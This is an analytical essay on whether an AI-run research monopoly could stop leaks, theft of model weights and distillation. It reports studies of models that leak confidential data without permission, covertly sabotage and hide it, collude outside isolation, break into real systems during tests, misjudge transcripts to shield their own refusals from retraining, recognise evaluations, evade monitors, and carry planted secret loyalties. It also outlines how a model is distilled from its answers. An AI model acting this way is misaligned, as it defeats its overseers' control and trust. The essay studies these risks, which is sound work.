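The test closest to a monopolist's situation is in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which simulated an AI company where a model worked as a team's assistant. The model found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result, and the company's leaders told the model to drop the matter. Another AI system played all the human colleagues, with instructions never to suggest going outside the company. Lynch and colleagues ran 13 models 20 times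 each and counted only cases where the model itself sent confidential information out without permission. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times, six models did so once each and six never did, for a total of 9 disclosures in 260 runs, or about 3.5%.

This count leaves out leaks that AIs make through people. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to reach outside auditors, so it gave a frightened junior employee the evidence and helped her word a question for a channel that other AI companies could read. It also told her that she might lose her job. Like the human resignations of 2026, this leak was a warning. Researchers at competing companies learned about a flawed safety test, but this would not have helped them train a better model.

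How often a model blows the whistle depends heavily on the model and what it reads. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle in 65% of runs when a document revealed a surveillance plan, and in none when the document was mundane. DeepSeek v3.2 never blew the whistle. *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* tested open models in 128 scenarios that hinted at wrongdoing, and some overrode their instructions up to 47.7% of the time by whistleblowing, taking data out or tampering with evidence.

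These figures don't measure how often this would happen in everyday use, because the researchers built the scenarios to provoke trouble. Lynch and colleagues also repeatedly adjusted their scenarios against particular models, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. A monopolist doing ordinary drug research would presumably see far fewer disclosures than one building weapons for a coup.

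An AI worker that objects to the research can also slow the leader down by sabotaging the work, without leaking anything. In another simulation, Lynch and colleagues had models run an experiment they had reason to think would harm another AI system. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, though many openly blocked or changed the work.

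*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that AI companies train their internal models to report theft, sabotage and breaches of safety rules, because employees may soon understand too little of the work to report such problems themselves. In one example, a model discovers that an outside account has access to unreleased models. A monopolist would want that report. But the same training might lead the model to report the monopolist, and the paper concedes that reports to outsiders could reveal sensitive information.

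### Aims of its own

A model might also develop a goal that nobody gave it and use the monopolist's secrets to pursue that goal. For example, a model with the goal of staying in operation might offer a rival the monopolist's training methods in return for computing power. The incidents that companies have reported so far look less calculated, and mostly involve models that broke rules to finish a task or score well on it.

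METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found in August that hundreds of OpenAI agents had communicated and acted together outside their task, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, ran a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

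Such behaviour seems to be much rarer in daily work. When Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 inside the company, it caught attempts to get round restrictions or reach services illegitimately in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and these were aimed at completing the user's task. An overeager worker can still leak by accident. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.7, which mentions a small number of cases where the model risked disclosing confidential information while working around a blocked tool. At a rate of 0.01%, a workforce producing a million responses a day would still make 100 attempts, even if very few of them leaked a secret.

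Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive bad aims that the company doesn't know about. It also lists reasons this judgment could be wrong, including that the models may be better at acting covertly than the company believes.

### Loyal to someone else

A model with a secret loyalty seems to work normally but covertly serves a particular person or organisation. Forethought compares such a model to a human spy, but notes that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about company leaders who plant loyalties to themselves. A monopolist would also have to worry about an employee who planted one for a rival. Dismissing that employee would not remove the loyalty, and if the AI workers trained the next model, they could pass it on.

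Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models of this kind. They trained open models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured him. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger this behaviour, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the right conditions.

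Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of questioning the models to detect the loyalty. They found nothing unless the questioner already knew which politician to ask about, and even then no method succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any model. Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor could pick out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it became less precise as they grew rarer. A monopolist would therefore do better to guard and read its training data than to question the finished model.

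A monopolist may have a better chance of preventing leaks than the experiment suggests. The questioners could not look inside the models, but a developer could, and earlier researchers have uncovered hidden objectives that way in controlled exercises. The models were also small and their loyalty was narrow, whereas an AI spy would have to recognise valuable secrets and get them to the right people. Lamerton and Roger needed far more training to install the narrow loyalty than a simple response to a fixed trigger, so the more flexible loyalty a spy needs would probably be harder still to install.

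### One flaw, many copies

The formula for human insiders treats each person as a separate risk, but copies of one model have the same weights, so they share whatever dispositions the training produced. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a flaw that would make it leak. If it has the flaw, a leak is almost certain when many copies get the opportunity, but without the flaw no copy will leak. The overall risk is about 5% whether the monopolist runs 100 copies or a million, although the monopolist takes that risk again with each new model. By contrast, a leak was practically certain among the 3,000 human insiders in the earlier example.

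That comparison favours AI workers, but disloyalty would be a much worse problem among them. Most of Fuchs's and Hall's colleagues were loyal, but if a monopolist's model were disloyal, all its workers could be disloyal.

Real models are not quite so consistent. Even Opus 4.7 kept quiet in 17 of its 20 runs. Each copy has the same probability of acting, and in a large workforce even a small probability is dangerous. The table covers a hypothetical case in which 500 copies each find the same alarming document and decide independently what to do.

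| Chance that one copy discloses | Chance that 20 test runs show nothing | Chance that at least one of 500 copies discloses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 82% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 39% |

The six models that disclosed nothing in 20 runs could therefore still be unsafe for a monopolist to use. The monopolist would need about 3,000 runs without a disclosure to be 95% confident that a model's true disclosure rate in that scenario was below one in a thousand.

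A monopolist could use several different models so as not to depend on one. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested to Davidson that AI systems as varied as people would be harder to recruit for a coup. Davidson replied that 10% of them might be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing, but a leak needs only one system. If three unrelated models each have a 5% chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is 14%. However, the flaw would affect only part of the workforce, and the other models might catch it.

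AI monitors would be less likely to catch a leak by an AI worker if both came from the same developer. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. The right answer was always no. When the judges learned that answering no would help train such refusals out of future models, five Claude models answered wrongly in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other developers. When answering yes would have that effect instead, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%.

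Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to care about, so other models might fail on other subjects. Clearer rules and an option to decline reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. A monopolist could have another developer's model supervise its workers, but if the monopolist is alone at the frontier, that model will be weaker than the workers it supervises. If the model ran on a rival's servers, supervision would also leak the research to that rival.

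### Testing, watching and retraining

The monopolist's best reply is that it can watch AI workers far more closely than it can watch people and put them through thousands of simulated temptations. After four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The search found no other cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four.

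Retraining also works on every copy of a model at once, whereas catching a spy stops only one person. Anthropic has reported substantial progress against the blackmail that its models attempted in simulations in 2025.

But models are becoming harder to monitor. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening. The underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some are weakening faster than expected. Monitors rely partly on the text in which a model reasons before it acts. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any reasoning. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also more likely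 than earlier ones to escape from a weakly protected simulation without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions, although the monitor caught nearly all the most complicated attempts.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) concludes that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

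Tests are losing some of their value too, because models increasingly recognise them. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, 凤凰网 reports. When Anthropic also looked inside the model during its audits, it found that in 43% of transcripts, awareness of being tested seemed to shape something the model chose to do, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Three thousand runs without a leak are much weaker evidence if the model knew that the secrets were fake.

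AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. It also has an advantage over monitoring people, whose private thoughts leave no transcript. But AI-run research would need the most capable models, which are proving the hardest to monitor.

### Whom should the model obey?

A ruler who feared his AI workers' scruples could train them to obey him alone, which would probably make them less likely to report him. *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* found that open models blew the whistle to outsiders less often after "abliteration", a procedure that removes much of a model's tendency to refuse requests.

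But a model that obeys every order from the ruler will also obey someone else using his credentials. A rival that stole those credentials, or forced him to hand them over, would command the whole AI workforce. Fuchs could give Moscow only what he had seen or worked out himself, whereas this rival could have the AI workers write up all the information they had. A model with more independent judgment might refuse suspicious orders, but it might refuse the ruler's orders too. The ruler could make stolen credentials less useful by requiring a second person to approve sensitive requests, but he would then depend on that person's loyalty as well.

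## Could a rival steal the AI researchers by copying their weights?

A rival that copied the weights of a ruler's AI workers could keep using them, whereas one that stole only his credentials could command them only until he noticed and locked it out. Thousands of people each held a piece of the know-how behind the atomic bomb, and no spy could have taken them all to Moscow. AI-run research would put much of this kind of know-how into one file. A model with two trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever copied it would have a trained research staff and could run as many copies as their chips allowed.

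Replacing human researchers with AI removes human leakers, but it could also make a single theft far more valuable. How much more valuable depends on why thieves often gained less than they expected from earlier technology thefts.

### Why stolen designs were not enough

In a 1995 study, later included in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Spinardi found that countries with a working nuclear weapon design still had to repeat most of the original work. Even with the design from Fuchs, the Soviet team took four years to build a weapon, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took. When Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 staff, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

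Britain was better placed, because more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. After the Americans ended the collaboration in 1946, these scientists helped write a manual from memory, hoping to spare Britain the laborious part. Copying the bomb still took five years. None of the scientists knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The team also could not stop the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that focus the blast on the core, from shrinking unevenly in their moulds, so it filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

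MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who said that a new colleague needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the country had only about 50 to 70 good designers. One tried to write down everything he knew in a classified textbook but gave up. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but said that these left out major parts of the physics and that only experience taught them when to trust the results.

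Some of them had a motive for saying so, since they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and wanted to show that nothing could replace testing. The Soviet and British projects also had to produce their own plutonium, so their length doesn't show how long the design alone would have taken. MacKenzie acknowledges both problems. Pakistan's experience is somewhat clearer. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a proven bomb design, but Pakistan still needed several years to master implosion.

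*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) extends the argument to modern weapons and adds that an imitator needs its own laboratories, machine tools and skilled workers to use stolen information. An American spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Modern projects also divide knowledge among so many people that a defector can bring only a fraction of it. The F-35 fighter, for example, employed more than 6,000 engineers.

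Gilli and Gilli contrast two attempts to catch up. Imperial Germany matched Britain's revolutionary battleship, the Dreadnought, within three to five years. China spied on American industry on a huge scale, but about twenty years after it started work on a stealth fighter, its plane was still inferior to the American F-22. Two cases can't prove a general rule, and the account of the Chinese case ends in 2018.

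In Gady's (2019) interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli disagreed with political scientists, who he said tended to believe that a sufficiently determined state would find a way to copy a technology. He said China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, and its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests for reasons its engineers couldn't find. He added that stolen designs may be incomplete, out of date or impossible to understand.

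### What changes when the stolen file can do the work

MacKenzie points out that copying a computer program is much easier than writing it, whereas re-creating tacit knowledge may be as hard as creating it the first time. Gilli and Gilli quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". But a thief can still steal know-how that is in a model's weights, by copying the weights like any other program.

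Unlike a stolen design, a stolen AI researcher could explain why a part has a particular shape, suggest a substitute for a material the rival can't buy, and plan the tests when the first attempt fails. It could also interpret other stolen documents that the rival's own engineers hadn't understood. Nor would it retire, as human experts do. The United States once lost the ability to make a material for its own nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. Recovering that ability took ten years and more than $90 million.

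| Obstacle for the rival | With a stolen weapon design | With a stolen AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit know-how | Stays with the original designers | Mostly comes with the weights |
| Knowledge divided among thousands of people | A spy brings a small part | The file brings the skills, but not the project's records |
| Gaps and errors in documents | Trial and error | The model helps to find and fix them |
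| Machines, materials and laboratories | The rival must build or buy them | The same, and it also needs chips |
| The leader's progress | The design goes out of date | The model goes out of date, perhaps much sooner |

The weights contain only what the model learned in training, which may not include how its developer trained it or what last week's experiments found. Those facts may exist only in code, notes and results stored elsewhere. If the monopolist kept these well apart from the weights, the thief would get something like a staff of excellent researchers who had never seen the project. They would still have a lot to learn, though they would probably learn it faster than Khariton's engineers did.

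In research on weapons or drugs, the physical obstacles would largely remain. An AI researcher could have told the Soviet navy exactly what was wrong with its propellers, but the navy would still have needed better milling machines. The AI could have helped design those too, but somebody would have had to build them. AI research has fewer such obstacles, since most of its experiments run on chips.

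Gilli and Gilli thought in 2019 that AI could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them. If that were still true of the monopolist's research, a stolen model would be worth much less, but the monopolist also could not have dismissed its human researchers. A thief therefore gains more from copying AI researchers when they are better at replacing people.

The thief might not be able to trust the stolen AI researchers, just as Beria did not trust his spies. The monopolist could have trained them to be secretly loyal to it and to do subtly bad work for anyone else. Lamerton and Roger found such loyalties hard to detect by questioning. However, a thief with the weights could also examine them directly, retrain the model, and test it on problems whose answers the thief already knew. A hidden loyalty would therefore probably slow the thief down rather than make the theft worthless.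 It would also be risky for the monopolist, whose own research depends on the same model.

### What else would the thief need?

A rival that copied the weights would be limited mainly by how many chips it had to run them. Suppose the monopolist has enough chips to run 100,000 AI researchers and the rival has a tenth as many, enough to run 10,000 with the same model. The monopolist will also have written software that spreads a large model efficiently over thousands of chips. If the rival's own version is half as efficient, it can run only 5,000 researchers, and it has to take chips from its other projects to do so. Five thousand excellent researchers would still transform most countries' research, but they would be competing with twenty times as many equally good ones.

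AI workers also use tools to run experiments, check results and keep notes. The rival would have to copy or rebuild these tools and find data to train a successor. This takes engineers, although the stolen model could do much of the engineering once it was running.

The rival would also want the monopolist's training methods, so that it could build later models itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made language models much more useful. A rival that had learned of this method before publication would not have gained a model, but it could have improved every model it trained afterward.

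A stolen AI researcher could reinvent some of the methods the thief failed to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also mention that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. The rival would still have to run the experiments, so stealing their results too would save it a good deal of computing power.

### How fast does a stolen model age?

The monopolist keeps training better models after the theft, so the stolen model falls behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give two growth rates that allow a rough estimate of how quickly this happens. Better methods have roughly tripled what developers can achieve with a given amount of computing power each year, and developers of the leading models have increased the computing power they use for training about fivefold a year. Together, "effective compute" has therefore grown about 15-fold a year.

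Suppose a rival that is 18 months behind steals the monopolist's best model once. Both sides then keep improving their own models at this rate. The rival uses the stolen model as a finished product but doesn't use it for research.

| Months after the theft | Monopolist's newest model, compared with the stolen one | Stolen model, compared with the rival's own newest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | 58 times the effective compute |
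| 6 | 4 times | 15 times |
| 12 | 15 times | 4 times |
| 18 | 58 times | Equal |

After 18 months, the rival's own models are as good as the stolen one, and the rival is 18 months behind again. The theft gave it a better model for a while but did not permanently narrow the gap. To keep up, it would have to steal each new model soon after the monopolist trained it.

The ratios exaggerate how quickly the model becomes useless, because 15 times the effective compute doesn't make a model 15 times as good. The estimate of growth in methods comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023, and AI-run research could be much faster. If the monopolist made a year's progress in three months, a stolen model would be as dated after three months as a year-old one is now.

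The example also leaves out the most valuable use of the stolen model, which is to speed up the rival's own research. If the model made that research one and a half times as fast for a year, the rival would gain six months and end up 12 months behind instead of 18. If the rival had stolen the training methods too, it could start from the monopolist's current level instead of having to catch up, and would then fall behind only as fast as the monopolist's research outpaced its own.

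Just after a theft, the monopolist's researchers would be no better than the thief's, since both would be running the same model. The monopolist's advantage would come from having more chips, more data and the records of its past experiments. A monopolist with many more chips could therefore keep its lead despite an occasional theft, while one whose lead came mainly from cleverness might lose most of it at once.

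A stolen model can end a monopoly even when it is out of date. If it can design a dangerous weapon, it can still do so after the monopolist has trained something better. The Soviet bomb of 1949 copied a four-year-old American design, and it worked. A single theft may be enough to thwart a ruler who wants to be the only one with some ability, while a company that only needs the best model on the market might lose a year or so of its lead.

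### How well do companies guard their weights?

The usual scale for rating the security of model weights comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to that summary, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels, each meant to protect against a more capable class of attacker than the last.

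| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

A monopolist with AI researchers worth stealing should expect to be a top priority for attackers, so it would need SL5. In May 2026 people were still working out what SL5 requires. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements, describes protection that could "plausibly", though not certainly, defeat attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

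Companies rarely say publicly where they are on the scale. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were not meant to stop states that specifically targeted the company. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, some developers still kept weights on researchers' own computers, though the speaker expected developers to increasingly keep weights only in data centres.

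Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI progress, is gloomier. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (80000_Hours, 2025), he recalled security staff at AI companies telling him that China had probably penetrated their companies already and that "if they really wanted something, they could take it". He thinks the companies avoid stronger security because it would slow them down in their race with one another. His account is second-hand, relies on unnamed people, and dates from September 2025. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from the intelligence agencies. Constantin also notes that OpenAI's board includes a former head of the National Security Agency, the main US electronic spying agency. These appointments don't establish that either company could keep out a determined state.

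As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights, according to Bengio and colleagues. That is only weak evidence of good security, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The victim may never notice the theft, or may notice and keep quiet. Weights have also leaked without a break-in. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers.

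A hostile state would have resources that a company can't match. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations ranked a national strategy for deterring such theft as the most important measure. They also gave high rankings to special hardware that protects a model while it runs and a tamper-resistant module that holds its weights. Some of the people who ran the study disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from the recommendations. But the study's conclusion that no single company can handle hostile states alone seems right. Needing help would push a private monopolist to work with its government, and the officials who helped to guard the weights would then become insiders too.

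Methods are harder to guard than weights because today they are in people's heads, messages and laptops as well as in code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who thought spying through people was highly feasible even for weak attackers. For the highest levels of protection, a company might have to isolate its buildings, vet its staff to government standards and restrict their travel and conversations. AI-run research should make such rules much less burdensome. It would also bring most of the methods into the same data centres as the weights, so the monopolist would have fewer places to guard, but a thief who got into one of them could take nearly everything.

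### Better attackers, better defenders

AI can help both to break into computer systems and to protect them. A monopolist with the strongest model has an advantage because it can search its own software for weaknesses before any rival has a model good enough to find them. It can also have AI workers monitor its systems around the clock and check every change to them. Gekker and colleagues list secure code and large-scale auditing among the benefits AI could bring to defenders.

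They also warn that AI may write insecure code faster than anyone can fix it. AI workers could also attack the systems they run on, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Even a rival with a worse model than the monopolist's could steal the weights if it found one weakness that the monopolist missed, or one person willing to let it in.

A successful theft would also narrow the monopolist's advantage as defender. The rival could use the stolen model to look for weaknesses in the monopolist's systems, as the monopolist itself does, and perhaps to steal the next model. The monopolist might still stay ahead, since it can examine its own systems in full and will soon have a better model. But it would have lost much of its head start when it most needed to find out how the thief got in.

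A rival that had to steal repeatedly to keep up would be much less likely to succeed than one that had to steal only once. Suppose very strong security has a 90% chance of preventing any theft over two years, and each two-year period is independent. Over six years, the chance of at least one theft would be 27%, but the chance of a theft in all three periods would be only 0.1%. In practice, a thief who had succeeded once might still have access, or a better idea of where to look, so the real chance of repeated theft would be higher. A monopolist could therefore reasonably hope to survive one theft, as long as it detected the theft and shut the thief out before training the next model.

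## What can rivals learn from products the monopolist releases?

A rival can learn a good deal from the monopolist's products without breaking into anything or recruiting anyone. Levin and colleagues surveyed managers, who rated taking a new product apart as the second-best way to learn about it, just behind independent research. AI-run research doesn't prevent this, because a customer can open up a machine whether people or AI systems designed it.

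### The bombers in Vladivostok

On 29 July 1944 an American B-29 bomber with electrical trouble landed at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, interned the crew and kept the plane. It soon had two more intact B-29s and the wreck of a fourth. The United States had repeatedly refused to supply the Soviets with the B-29, the most advanced bomber in the world. The Soviet air force had about 32 working four-engine bombers of its own, all outdated.

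On 22 June 1945 Stalin ordered an exact copy of the American B-29 bomber within two years. Andrei Tupolev, the designer he put in charge, was already developing his own bomber and thought copying was foolhardy. But Stalin had a good reason to insist, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, because changing one part would force changes to others, and each would take time.

Tupolev's team took one plane apart, kept the second as a reference and went on flying the third. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 drawings. Tupolev then had to coordinate 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes.

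The drawings did not show the factories how to make the parts. The B-29's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, and Soviet mills could not produce that thickness. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), engineers worked out how strong each aluminium part had to be and whether a slightly thicker or thinner Soviet sheet would do. They used sheets from 0.8 to 1.8 millimetres thick, and the finished plane weighed only about 1% more than the original. They also had to find out what the American plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were made of.

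Tupolev used a Soviet engine descended from American Wright engines, which Soviet factories had built under licence for years. But Soviet industry could not make tyres big enough for the landing gear, even with the originals to examine, so agents went abroad to buy war-surplus tyres.

The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. It was fully in service with air force regiments in 1948 and 1949, four or five years after the B-29 entered combat. Its engines overheated, as the B-29's had, and its propellers, de-icing and landing gear also had problems. According to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, the Soviet air force had not expected a long-range bomber of its own until the early 1950s, so copying probably saved a few years.

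Soviet industry also learned how to build such aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the project with modernising the whole industry, down to its smallest suppliers, and Soviet space engineers later borrowed Tupolev's way of managing the project. But the industry remained behind the West. The Tu-4 could have reached New York only on a one-way flight, and jets soon made it obsolete. It could still deliver an atomic bomb, and it dropped one in a Soviet test in October 1951.

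### A computer that was old when it arrived

The Soviet Union had less success with computers. In 1964 and 1965 IBM introduced the System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs, and by 1970 it had built more than 35,000. The Soviet Union and its allies decided to build a compatible family, known as Ryad. They hoped that copying the 360 would save time and money, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, and it would also let them use the huge stock of programs written for it.

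The first prototypes of the ES-1020, a small model, appeared in 1971. A factory in Minsk made a small batch, but the machines were back there for redesign within two months. Six of the seven planned models were ready to exhibit in May 1973, though not all were in production, and production of the largest did not begin until 1977. The tape drives, printers and other attached equipment were worse than the computers. In 1973 customers could order only about half of the promised equipment, most of it at the level IBM had reached in the mid-1960s. Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, described the family as effectively a reverse-engineered 360, and as backward by the Western and Japanese standards of the day. Western experts quoted by *Time* put the Soviet lag in computers at three to ten years and did not think it was shrinking.

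*Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) distinguishes a product from the know-how needed to design, build, maintain and use it. Selling a product passes on that know-how only if buyers can work it out from the product. By examining a mainframe, rivals can learn which instructions it carries out and which circuits it uses, but not how to make thousands of reliable circuits or run a service department that keeps customers' machines working.

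Copying was one reason the Soviet Union stayed behind. Goodman also blames weak supporting industries, limits on foreign travel and planners who were slow to see what computers were good for. The first Soviet family of compatible computers, the Ural-10, was not a close copy of IBM's machines, and he doubts that Soviet industry ever built more than 1,000 of them. Ryad was an improvement for its users, whose old card readers had crushed their cards, but IBM had newer machines by the time they got it. Being several years behind mattered less for the Tu-4, because a bomber of that age could still destroy a city.

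### How to copy a model from its answers

Most customers of an AI company never receive the model itself. It stays on the company's computers, and they send it questions over the internet, so they can't take it apart as Tupolev took apart the B-29. But they can keep its answers, and a rival can use those to train a model of its own. Distillation in this form usually goes as follows:

1. The rival chooses an ability it wants, such as repairing software, and prepares thousands of tasks that require it.
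2. It gives the tasks to the monopolist's model, called the teacher. It saves the answers, any reasoning the teacher shows and, if the teacher works as an agent, the actions it takes.
3. It discards bad answers, such as code that fails its tests.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the answers that remain.
5. It may then let the student practise on similar tasks and reward it for succeeding, which is called reinforcement learning. The teacher can help by marking the student's work.

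In the fourth step, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. If x is the task and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the student's error is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gave to each token the teacher actually used. A token to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the error, and one to which it gave 50% adds only 0.7. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total.

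The rival doesn't need to understand why the teacher's answers are good. Tupolev's engineers had to work out how to make each part they had measured, but the rival's training process finds weights that reproduce the teacher's answers. A rival can therefore get more from a model's answers than from taking most products apart. It still doesn't learn how the monopolist trained the teacher, so it needs its own research to go beyond what the teacher can do.

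### What the student learns

AI companies have long distilled their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In 2023, Stanford researchers showed that outsiders could easily do something similar when they trained a small open model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $600. Later that year, Berkeley researchers found that models trained this way copied the original model's style much better than its factual accuracy.

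Models trained on another model's outputs have recently learned to carry out long tasks. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the visible outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and OpenAI's short summaries of its reasoning. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, which tests the use of simulated apps, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs.

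The researchers also used an open teacher to measure how much the reasoning mattered. Training on the teacher's actions alone raised Qwen3-4B's AppWorld score from 7% to 18%, and adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. The student never saw the teacher's full reasoning, but it could still reason in its own way and act like the teacher.

These are large gains for a very small model that at first failed almost every task, but they don't show that a rival could bring its best model up to the teacher's level this way. The student still failed more than half of the AppWorld tasks and left nearly three-quarters of the software bugs unfixed.

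A student may also learn only what the rival asks the teacher about. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American open models on the outputs of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The students got better at financial reasoning but did not pick up the teacher's censorship of subjects sensitive in China. In another comparison, a model trained on its own outputs scored as well as one trained on the stronger teacher's. Yu and colleagues work for a company that offers AI to the finance industry, so they had some stake in both findings. Even so, the second finding suggests that a student that improves after distillation may not have needed the teacher.

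Companies try to make distillation harder by hiding the model's full reasoning, which shows false starts and corrections as well as the answer. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that student models OpenAI trained on coding and defensive security tasks did better when given the exact reasoning than when given summaries. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that this advantage can disappear when the student is trained with reinforcement learning after distillation. Data that anyone could easily get from current services then helped the student as much as the full hidden reasoning did. OpenAI's student models had only a little reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference. A serious rival would presumably do more, so hiding the reasoning probably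 protects a monopolist less than OpenAI's result suggests.

### Who has been copying whom?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking other models' answers |
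| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools, operating computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using and coordinating tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies reached it through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic says it traced some of the traffic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to senior staff at Moonshot. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

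In September three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (which handles cybersecurity), accused six companies of distilling US companies' AI models on an industrial scale. The six are the three already named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

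One of the agencies' claims suggests that copying can be very fast. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Yu and colleagues were comparing their own models with Kimi K3 by 29 July. If the agencies are right, a competitor's product included data from Fable 5 within about seven weeks of its release.

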